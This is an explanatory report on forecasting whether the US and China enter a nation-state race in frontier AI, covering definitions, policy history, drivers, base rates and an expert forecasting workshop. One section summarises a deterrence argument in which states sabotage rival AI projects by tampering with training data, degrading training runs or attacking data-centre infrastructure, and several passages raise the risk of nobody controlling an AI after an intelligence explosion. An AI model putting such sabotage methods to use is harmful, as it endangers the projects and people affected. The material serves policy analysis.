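# Forecasting a nation-state race in frontier AI, and how it would change what AI companies do

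## What would count as a nation-state race

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks for users. Private companies build them, but governments, above all those of the United States and China, increasingly describe the work as a contest between countries, and some have begun to act on that description. If the contest becomes a race between states, it could change how much the companies spend on making their models safe and secure, and how they decide which models to release, to whom and when. Forecasters first have to decide what would count as such a race, and writers use the word "race" to mean very different things.

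### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on large bodies of text and other data. The American labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. The Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that companies in these two countries lead the rest of the world by a wide margin. He added that the Chinese firms with the most advanced models are civilian businesses with little or no link to the military.

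Chinese and American models are close enough for talk of a race to make sense. *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War*, published in Modern Diplomacy, estimated that in April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 model trailed its American equivalent by three to six months. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

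Much of the talk concerns a further goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ in how much they require. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires only that a system equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires that it perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains a stricter definition, a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country could win a race to AGI under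 the loosest of these definitions years before it won under the strictest.

Training and running such models takes an enormous amount of computation, which labs do on specialised processors (GPUs) in data centres. The American firms Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced ones. A government can stop chips at a border more easily than it can stop research ideas from spreading or thieves from copying a model's weights, because chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers.

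Triolo traces the American use of that lever to two ideas. Researchers worried about the misuse of AI had proposed "compute governance", which means controlling AI development through the hardware it needs. Separately, officials in Washington had become interested in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily make. Around 2021 and 2022, the general concern about misuse narrowed to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the export of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The controls also applied outside the United States and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Triolo thinks the policy is a damaging mistake, but the account of how chips became the lever does not depend on that view.

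### Three meanings of "race"

AI companies would compete with each other even if no government took an interest. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts only the race among companies. He argues that China's strategy prioritises long-term development and that Silicon Valley is the one pursuing superintelligence.

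Politicians, executives and journalists can talk about a race between countries that no government has joined, and on some accounts technology companies did much to spread such talk. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. The distinction matters for forecasting because talk of a race may help to cause one, since a government that hears a rival announce a race has a reason to start competing.

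In this report, a nation-state race is competition in which governments, and not only companies, act to reach more capable AI before a rival state. The most careful published definition, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is narrower. Under it, an actor races to AGI if it acts on frontier AI mainly to speed up its own development and so get there before others. Such an actor gives priority to avoiding anything that slows its own labs and to trying to slow its competitors. The definition also requires a prize, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take to be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. They argue that competition without some such end point is not a race, which is why countries do not race in gross domestic product.

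Two legal critics writing in Lawfare would reject the idea of an AI race altogether, because a race implies a finish line and, they argue, AI competition has none. They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. They may well be right, and that is a reason to doubt anyone who promises that a country can "win". But their objection matters less for deciding when a race begins, because governments can start to act as though there were a finish line whether or not one exists.

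A harder problem for the narrower definition is that it depends on motive. Outsiders can see that a government has banned the sale of a chip, but they can rarely tell whether its main aim was to reach AGI first, keep the chip out of missile laboratories, or please a domestic industry. A forecast needs events that people can agree happened even if they disagree about the motive.

### Four thresholds

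The four thresholds below were devised for this report and are not standard terms in the literature. Each is defined by conduct that an outsider could in principle observe, and each leaves the companies in a different position. The examples are invented.

*Declared rivalry* begins when leaders publicly describe frontier AI as a contest with a rival state. For example, a prime minister might tell parliament that the country must have the most capable AI before its neighbour does, but then change no laws or budgets. The labs would gain little beyond an argument to use with regulators.

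*Support and denial* means that a state helps its own labs and restricts a rival's access to chips, models or talent. For example, a government might sell its labs cheap electricity from state-owned dams while forbidding its chip makers to supply the rival. Both are required, because subsidies alone are ordinary industrial policy and an export ban alone may serve another purpose. At this point the contest affects the companies' costs and which customers they may serve, but they still run their own affairs.

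*State direction* means that a government has a binding say in what labs train, whom they serve or when they release models. For example, a ministry might order a lab to withhold a finished model from foreign customers for six months. The lab must comply, but it still owns the model and plans the next one. Advice does not count, nor do requests that the lab is free to refuse.

In a *state project*, a government decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the resulting model. The state does not have to own the labs. For example, a defence ministry could gather the country's best chips at one guarded site, set the date of the training run and take delivery of the model, while the engineers still drew salaries from their old employers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development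 under its direct control, and pointed to a route that stops short of literal nationalisation. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts, and lets it control the distribution of materials and facilities needed for the work. If the government used these powers extensively enough, nobody outside the project could have the computing power for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse noted doubts about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

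A country can cross these thresholds in any order. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was a state project that its leaders kept secret until August 1945, so the public declaration came last. A country whose law requires official approval for every new AI product already has state direction, but this would not show that a race was on, since the law may not be aimed at a rival and the approval procedure might slow the labs down. A government can also cross back over a threshold, for instance by letting its rival buy chips again.

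### From China's 2017 plan to the "Manhattan Project" proposal of 2024

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says China must seize the initiative. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and some of its technologies to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, five years before the United States broadly restricted advanced chip exports to China.

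Much of the plan concerns the size of the AI industry and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and cities, and the State Council left the choice of technical direction largely to companies. The goal of leading the whole field by 2030 is different from trying to build one decisive system first, but readers abroad often took the plan as the start of a race.

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin remarked that whoever leads in AI "will become the leader in the world". Everitt and colleagues, surveying policy in May 2018, quoted the line as typical of a growing rhetoric about an AI "arms race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written in November 2017 that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that an AI arms race "is coming", but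 as many overlapping races rather than a duel between the United States and China, because AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon.

The view of AI as a two-country race still became dominant in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the change to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Members of the Biden administration grew concerned that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first lasting dominance.

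In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the commission's ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

The proposed steps were milder than the name. The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to fund them. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", which puts an order ahead of others at American suppliers. Both measures belong to support and denial, and would leave the labs in charge of training. Only the word "acquiring" and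 the comparison with the bomb suggest a state project. The recommendation was also not binding, so it is good evidence of how official Washington had come to talk by late 2024, but weaker evidence of what the government would do.

### Why the starting date moves

Two forecasters who agree on every event in this history can still date the race differently if they define it differently. Suppose one counts declared rivalry as the start, reads the Chinese plan and Putin's remark as declarations, and dates the race to 2017. The other requires a state project, which the United States did not have in September 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse described AI development as mainly private and subject to minimal oversight. If the second forecaster expects such a project in 2028, their dates are eleven years apart.

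Even after choosing a threshold, people can disagree about when it was crossed. A strict reader may date declared rivalry later than the Chinese plan, because the plan's opening refers to "major developed countries" and names no rival. Support and denial is also hard to date. The chip controls of October 2022 are a clear case of denial, but it is debatable when the American government began to help its labs rather than leave them alone. These disagreements are over a few years, and evidence can narrow them.

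Published assessments differ for the same reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments had invested little in cutting-edge systems, talented people still moved between labs and countries, and many frontier models had open weights, meaning that their developers had published the parameters for anyone to run and change. The first two observations are direct evidence about support and denial. Open weights are weaker evidence, because a company may publish a model to win customers while its government races.

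In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" that the two countries were racing. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. The loosening is fair evidence against a settled policy of denial. The nuclear comparison sets a much higher bar. Governments ran the bomb programmes from the start, so a forecaster who adopts the comparison comes close to requiring a state-run AI project before calling the competition a race. The Hoover Institution's working paper of the same year describes a race between superpowers as already in progress, so it must use a lower threshold.

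## What draws governments in, and what holds them back

Writers on the subject give four reasons why a government that has left frontier AI to companies might step in: a belief that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others, a shock that alarms officials, fear of what a rival is building, and lobbying by the companies. Several of these usually operate at once, but they have different thresholds for prompting government action and work at different speeds.

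### Belief in a decisive advantage

If AI systems could do most human work, including research, a country could run huge numbers of them and improve its economy, its science and eventually its armed forces much faster than its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

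They see two possible military advantages. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but its rivals would keep their nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrent, perhaps because AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list four things a government must believe to accept this argument: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly which country gets it, and that some other country is racing or about to. A government that believes all four is in a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The table shows the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum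 assign to one state, first on the racers' assumptions and then after two corrections. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome | Racers' assumptions | Dangers of a mutual race counted | Prize also in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give a country dominance, because dominance may require a very large lead. A system at step 30 on a scale of capability might overwhelm one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can train their own models on the leading model's answers or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five reliably keeps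 out a well-resourced state's best efforts. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might create a large lead. But it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, in which case the leading country would have no advantage to use.

Others dispute the military argument. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suspect that people cannot judge this, any more than gorillas could work out how humans might defeat them. On the commercial side, usage data from the coding tool Cursor showed the top model changing nearly every month in 2025. The Asia Society infers that advantage is passing from whoever builds the best model to whoever deploys AI most effectively. The data are good evidence about today's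 products, but weaker evidence about a system that could do its own research.

These objections show a little less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim. The two conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state that races alone now does no better than it would under mutual restraint. But in the last column of the table, a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. So their case depends on a further claim, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

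For a forecast, officials' beliefs about the prize matter more than whether it exists. The Biden officials who believed in it tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Their successors were divided. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Donald Trump, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips to China. Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", fits either view. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical, in which case even a sound argument would not persuade them.

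### A shock

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects events to convince the sceptics. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), he compares people who now foresee superintelligence to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Other scientists at first thought a bomb was a remote possibility and mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter that Albert Einstein sent to the president, and the government set up a committee, which took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale American effort began only in December 1941.

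In Aschenbrenner's reading, experimental results convinced most of the scientists, who then convinced the government. For AI, he expects "terrifying demonstrations" to have the same effect, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. Discovering Chinese spies inside the labs might too. The labs would then merge more or less voluntarily into a state project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. His other precedent is Covid. New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows shortly before the country shut down, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

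The comparison is more persuasive about the delay than about what governments do afterwards. The atomic scientists worked during a world war, and no company was selling atomic bombs, so only the state would build one. AI labs already have capital and customers, so a frightened government can regulate or buy their models without taking charge of training. Aschenbrenner argues that, without a world war, a formidable Chinese programme would create the urgency. He also chose two warnings that governments eventually heeded, and a fair comparison would include warnings they never acted on.

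Something like his demonstration came in April 2026, with an Anthropic model called Mythos that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026), Vice President JD Vance was alarmed after a briefing and warned the heads of the main AI companies that such models could enable cyberattacks for which local governments were unprepared. Officials asked Anthropic to pause wider access and considered an executive order to create formal oversight of the most advanced models. They also opposed a plan to admit some 70 more organisations, according to Futurism's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. Sacks publicly wondered whether Anthropic was the "boy who cried wolf", as Szilard's colleagues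 had wondered about him. In early June, Trump issued a new order on AI and Anthropic expanded its access programme (Lohrmann, 2026, *The Mythos Race*).

The White House reacted within weeks, whereas Roosevelt's government took more than two years. But the White House was frightened by an American model, and it responded by talking less about beating China and more about oversight. The requests to Anthropic also fall short of state direction because, as far as these accounts show, the company could have refused them.

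An earlier shock, from abroad, had the opposite effect. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 that had cost a fraction as much to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and tech leaders and officials took up the phrase, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (2025). Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to have rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had rescinded it the same day R1 was released, so R1 gave the administration a justification for helping its labs but was not its original motive. Still, a forecast that a shock will bring governments in should specify whose model will cause it.

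### Fear of the rival's programme

A government may also act because it thinks its rival already has. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two states can easily disagree about which is ahead. This uncertainty makes each state's precautions look to the other like preparations. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group describe a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese countermeasures each prompt more of the other.

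Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the United States races because it expects China to, it gives China reason to conclude that restraint is hopeless. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race once the idea of a race is widely accepted, whatever its present aims. Declaring a race in one country can also weaken the advocates of caution in another. The opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, places the United States in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, though this is only one person's remark.

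Forecasts can also influence whether governments join the race. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was descriptive, yet his essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. If a forecast persuades officials to start a state project, the forecast comes true, but that doesn't show the project would have happened without it. A convincing forecast of a dangerous race might instead lead both governments to agree on limits, and the forecaster would then look wrong.

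Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would deter a state from bidding for dominance. If the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence, satellites would spot it, and China would not wait to find out whether the Americans gained a monopoly or lost control of their AI. China would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with the training data or hackers to degrade the training run so that the model turned out mediocre. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. Since each state can do this to the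 other, they argue, neither can expect to complete such a project. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence might not hold for long. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that it is stable only while states can monitor and attack each other's projects. Each project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, which would leave fewer targets to bomb. They also point out that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, unless an intelligence explosion was clearly under way.

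A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because if being first is worth almost everything, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. This argument depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, so any doubt about that advantage is also a reason to doubt that states would rush. The sabotage argument partly depends on it too, though a state might also sabotage a rival's project simply because it feared the rival would lose control of the system.

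If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a government could become deeply involved in frontier AI through its intelligence agencies without starting a state project. Sabotage by those agencies would be mostly secret, so outsiders might see only training runs that did worse than expected for no clear reason.

### Lobbying by companies

*Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors, two of whom had already done much to promote competition with China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 urged a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Both examples come from research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling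 Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which Liu summarised in Transformer.

In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. An official later concluded that the warning was only a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

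There is little doubt about what the companies said, but it is harder to show that they changed what governments did. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir were pressing for more. But defence officials had their own reasons to want the money, and the secretary of defense had been warning about China's ambitions since 2019. The literature review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. Companies probably amplified a fear that many officials already had.

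Some of the people who tell the story believe it, as Liu acknowledges and so do Rendall and colleagues. Part of the influence came from people with no product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes (and the main funder of Transformer), supported two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Other cases are mixed. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. He has a financial stake in the race story, but someone who sincerely believed it would invest the same way.

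A better test of whether a company believes in the race is what it does when acting on that belief costs it money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided". In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee described China as "a useful bogeyman until Big Tech is interested in selling Beijing its wares".

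So lobbying can weaken denial as well as strengthen it. It also seems unlikely to lead a government to start a state project. In the record Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors assembled, companies ask for contracts, cheaper infrastructure, lighter rules and chip policies that suit them, and nobody asks the government to take over training.

### What holds governments back

Several of the obstacles also came up at a 2025 expert workshop on government involvement. The most obvious is faith in markets. The Action Plan promised to remove regulation and speed up building, which helps the labs and leaves them in charge. At about the same time, the administration annoyed national security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). But the same administration considered formal oversight within weeks of seeing Mythos. Pro-market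 officials may resist an argument about superintelligence for years and then change their minds after one alarming briefing.

Governments also lack people who understand the technology. Early in 2025, the federal government dismissed most of its AI specialists in a drive to cut staff, according to Rendall and colleagues. At a May 2026 cybersecurity event covered in MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*, a White House budget official said the government was still working out the full implications of models like Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a month later agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to access and use Mythos. This shortage of expertise slows officials down and also affects what they choose to do. Another White House official at the May event said that companies' abilities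 "often outpace governments", so close partnership was necessary. Officials who need a lab's engineers to explain its model are more likely to sign a contract with the lab than to take it over.

Money is a serious obstacle to a government running its own AI project, but hardly any obstacle to directing private labs, since ordering one to delay a release costs the government almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, or about $120 billion in today's economy. The Pentagon's whole AI request for 2024 was less than a sixtieth of that, and Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Congress found far larger sums within weeks during Covid, but by then every voter could see the emergency.

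Officials may also fail to notice progress in time. Amy Zegart, an intelligence scholar interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *China’s AI Breakthrough*, said DeepSeek had taken the American government by surprise and called it a near miss. DeepSeek had released its model for anyone to try, whereas a lab that kept its best system for internal use would give officials much less to notice. Legislation would also lag behind very fast progress. If AI research sped up tenfold, the six months it took to pass a law would bring five years' worth of progress at the old rate.

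### How much warning there would be

Lobbying works slowly and mostly in the open. Schmidt's commission called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, more than a year before the Biden administration imposed its own in October 2022. Fear of a rival also tends to build publicly, as countries respond to each other's export bans, although a secret intelligence report could push it to a crisis point without any outsider knowing. Belief in a decisive advantage spreads gradually among experts, but how strongly a government holds it can change in a day when new officials take office, a date known in advance in countries with fixed elections.

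Nobody can predict when a shock will come, and the reaction to Mythos suggests that officials may need only weeks to respond. In that time they can take only measures that need little money or preparation, such as requests, export bans and orders to withhold a model. A forecaster who follows budgets and speeches could therefore expect some warning of support and denial, but might get almost no warning of state direction. The decision to start a state project could be just as sudden, and perhaps secret, but assembling the necessary chips, electricity and site would still take months at least.

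## Estimates from history, expert panels and prediction markets

Forecasters who cannot count on warning signs can start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust it for what is different this time. For example, to estimate whether a new railway will open late, they would first look up what share of earlier railways did. With frontier AI, the hard part is deciding which past cases are comparable, because nobody has built anything much like AGI before.

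### How often the US government controlled new technologies

An exploratory study used this method to estimate how likely the US government is to control the first AGI. It drew on policy researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's list of important technologies since 1880, which includes the automobile, the laser and the first synthetic virus. A technology counts as government-controlled if, just before it first succeeded, the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Where several groups shared the work, the government gets partial credit, such as a third of a point for the digital computer. By this count, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28%.

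The author also split the list by whether the United States was in a world war or the Cold War at the time, and by cost. A technology counts as high-cost if the final developer spent the equivalent of more than a billion dollars today on it, adjusted for the size of the economy.

| Group | Technologies | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
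| Peace | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

To turn these shares into a forecast, the author had to assume how peaceful the years before AGI will be and when AGI will arrive. For the arrival date, they used an online forecasting site's 56% chance of AGI within ten years, which leaves 44% for later.

In the peaceful scenario, all of the next ten years are peaceful, so the rate for that decade is 19%. After that, four years in five are peaceful, and the rate is 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 35% = 22.2%. Weighting the two periods by the chance that AGI arrives in each gives 0.56 × 19% + 0.44 × 22.2%, or about 20%.

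If the United States and China spend the whole decade in a cold war, the rate is 35%. In the other scenario, seven in ten of the later years are peaceful, so the rate is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% = 23.8%. Weighting the two scenarios at 56% and 44% gives 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8%, or about 30%.

So a decade of cold war adds about ten percentage points. The arrival date of general AI matters much less. By mid-2026, forecasters on the same site, Metaculus, put the chance of a first general AI system by October 2036 at about 75%. Using 75% instead of 56% changes the two results to 20% and 32%.

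The samples are too small to show that war or cost affects the rate of government control. If one wartime technology moved from government to private control and one peacetime technology moved the other way, both rates would be 28%. Moving one of the three costly government technologies to private control would lower the high-cost rate to 25%, almost the same as the rate for cheaper ones. The overall rate of 28% is also uncertain. If the list were a random sample, which it isn't, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 15% to 47%.

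The list's contents also have problems. One reader complained that it mixes whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with narrow feats of virology. The author concedes that it omits CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter. The same reader pointed out that the answer depends on which stage of a technology one looks at. AI is already a private invention if judged by who had the original idea, because the scientists who devised neural networks had little government help. The author replied that nobody yet knows which step towards AGI will prove crucial.

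The list includes foreign inventions, such as the automobile, which the US government had no chance to control. A forecaster who already expects an American developer to reach AGI first should therefore start from a number higher than 28%.

### The 2025 workshop

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), Anderson-Samways and Delaney narrowed the question to American developers. Their organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put it to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy in a three-hour online workshop. The experts' past workplaces included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

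The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first wrote down their estimates and reasons in private. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, argued with one another and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged. The protocol is based on the older Delphi method but, unlike Delphi, doesn't require participants to reach a consensus.

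The organisers asked about "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading teams working on new algorithms and model designs progress ten times as fast. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the system. It would qualify if judges who didn't know which teams had used it rated the work as equally good. The organisers rejected the existing definitions of advanced AI because some were too vague to forecast, some might fit a system that was not very transformative, and others covered only one kind of impact, such as military or economic.

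A project counted as government-led only if the US government both controlled training and acquired the model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two examples that would not qualify. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and has the power to halt it but never does, and the company deploys the model itself. In the other, the law requires a company to give the government a copy of any militarily important model, but the government has no part in training it.

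The organisers asked participants for the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires AIR-10, given that it is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. To help participants answer, they sorted 35 past American innovations into five reference classes, each sharing some feature with AIR-10.

| Reference class | Government-led | Feature shared with AIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
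| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | Possibly very expensive |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Hard to build, with an uncertain payoff |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Both beneficial and harmful uses |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Uses in many industries |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% | Same field |

Participants also had a statistical tool that combined the classes. Weighting each class equally gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

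The participants' own average was much lower, at 34%, and they had good reason to discount the history. The case for using megaprojects is that governments have more money than any company, but AI companies already spend on that scale, and one participant doubted that the government would want to match them. Earlier AI developments come from the right industry, but few mattered much to national security, so 23% may be too low.

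The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. With five or six people in each group, one or two strong opinions could account for much of that gap.

The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers told participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information, and to give a range that would very probably contain that forecaster's probability for the event. The width shows how much participants thought better information could change their estimates.

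They also divided the 34% among five forms that a project might take:

- **A consortium of several labs, 14%.** Four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. Two noted that the definition was broad, since any project with two or more labs counted.
- **One private contractor, 9%.** The companies are trying to build AIR-10 anyway, and a contract would bring money and perhaps legal protection.
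- **A government laboratory, 4%.** Such laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent.
- **Nationalisation partway through, 4%.** Two participants thought the government would be more likely to seize a model after seeing impressive results than while it was still in training.
- **Legal compulsion of one company, 3%.** Five participants thought this would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

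If a government-led project did succeed, participants put the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it at 46%.

Several of the participants' doubts about a government project concerned timing. Four said AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three expected the government to acquire a powerful system only after a company had built it, which would not count. One thought officials would overlook AIR-10 and react only to a later, more striking ability. But three participants said a government project would be more likely if China were close to matching the United States.

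Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that the history and the discussion changed participants' estimates fairly little on average. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates somewhat after seeing the reference classes, but participants mostly kept their positions relative to one another. Initial estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the final ones (an R² of 0.9). Participants did not become more confident either. The average interval was 49 percentage points wide at the start and 50 at the end.

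The 34% is better read as the middle of a range of views than as a shared judgement, because informed people still disagreed this much after exchanging reasons for three hours. There is also little evidence that such panels can forecast this far ahead. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite two studies of the Delphi method over long periods, and one study of expert forecasters that covered only slow-changing trends.

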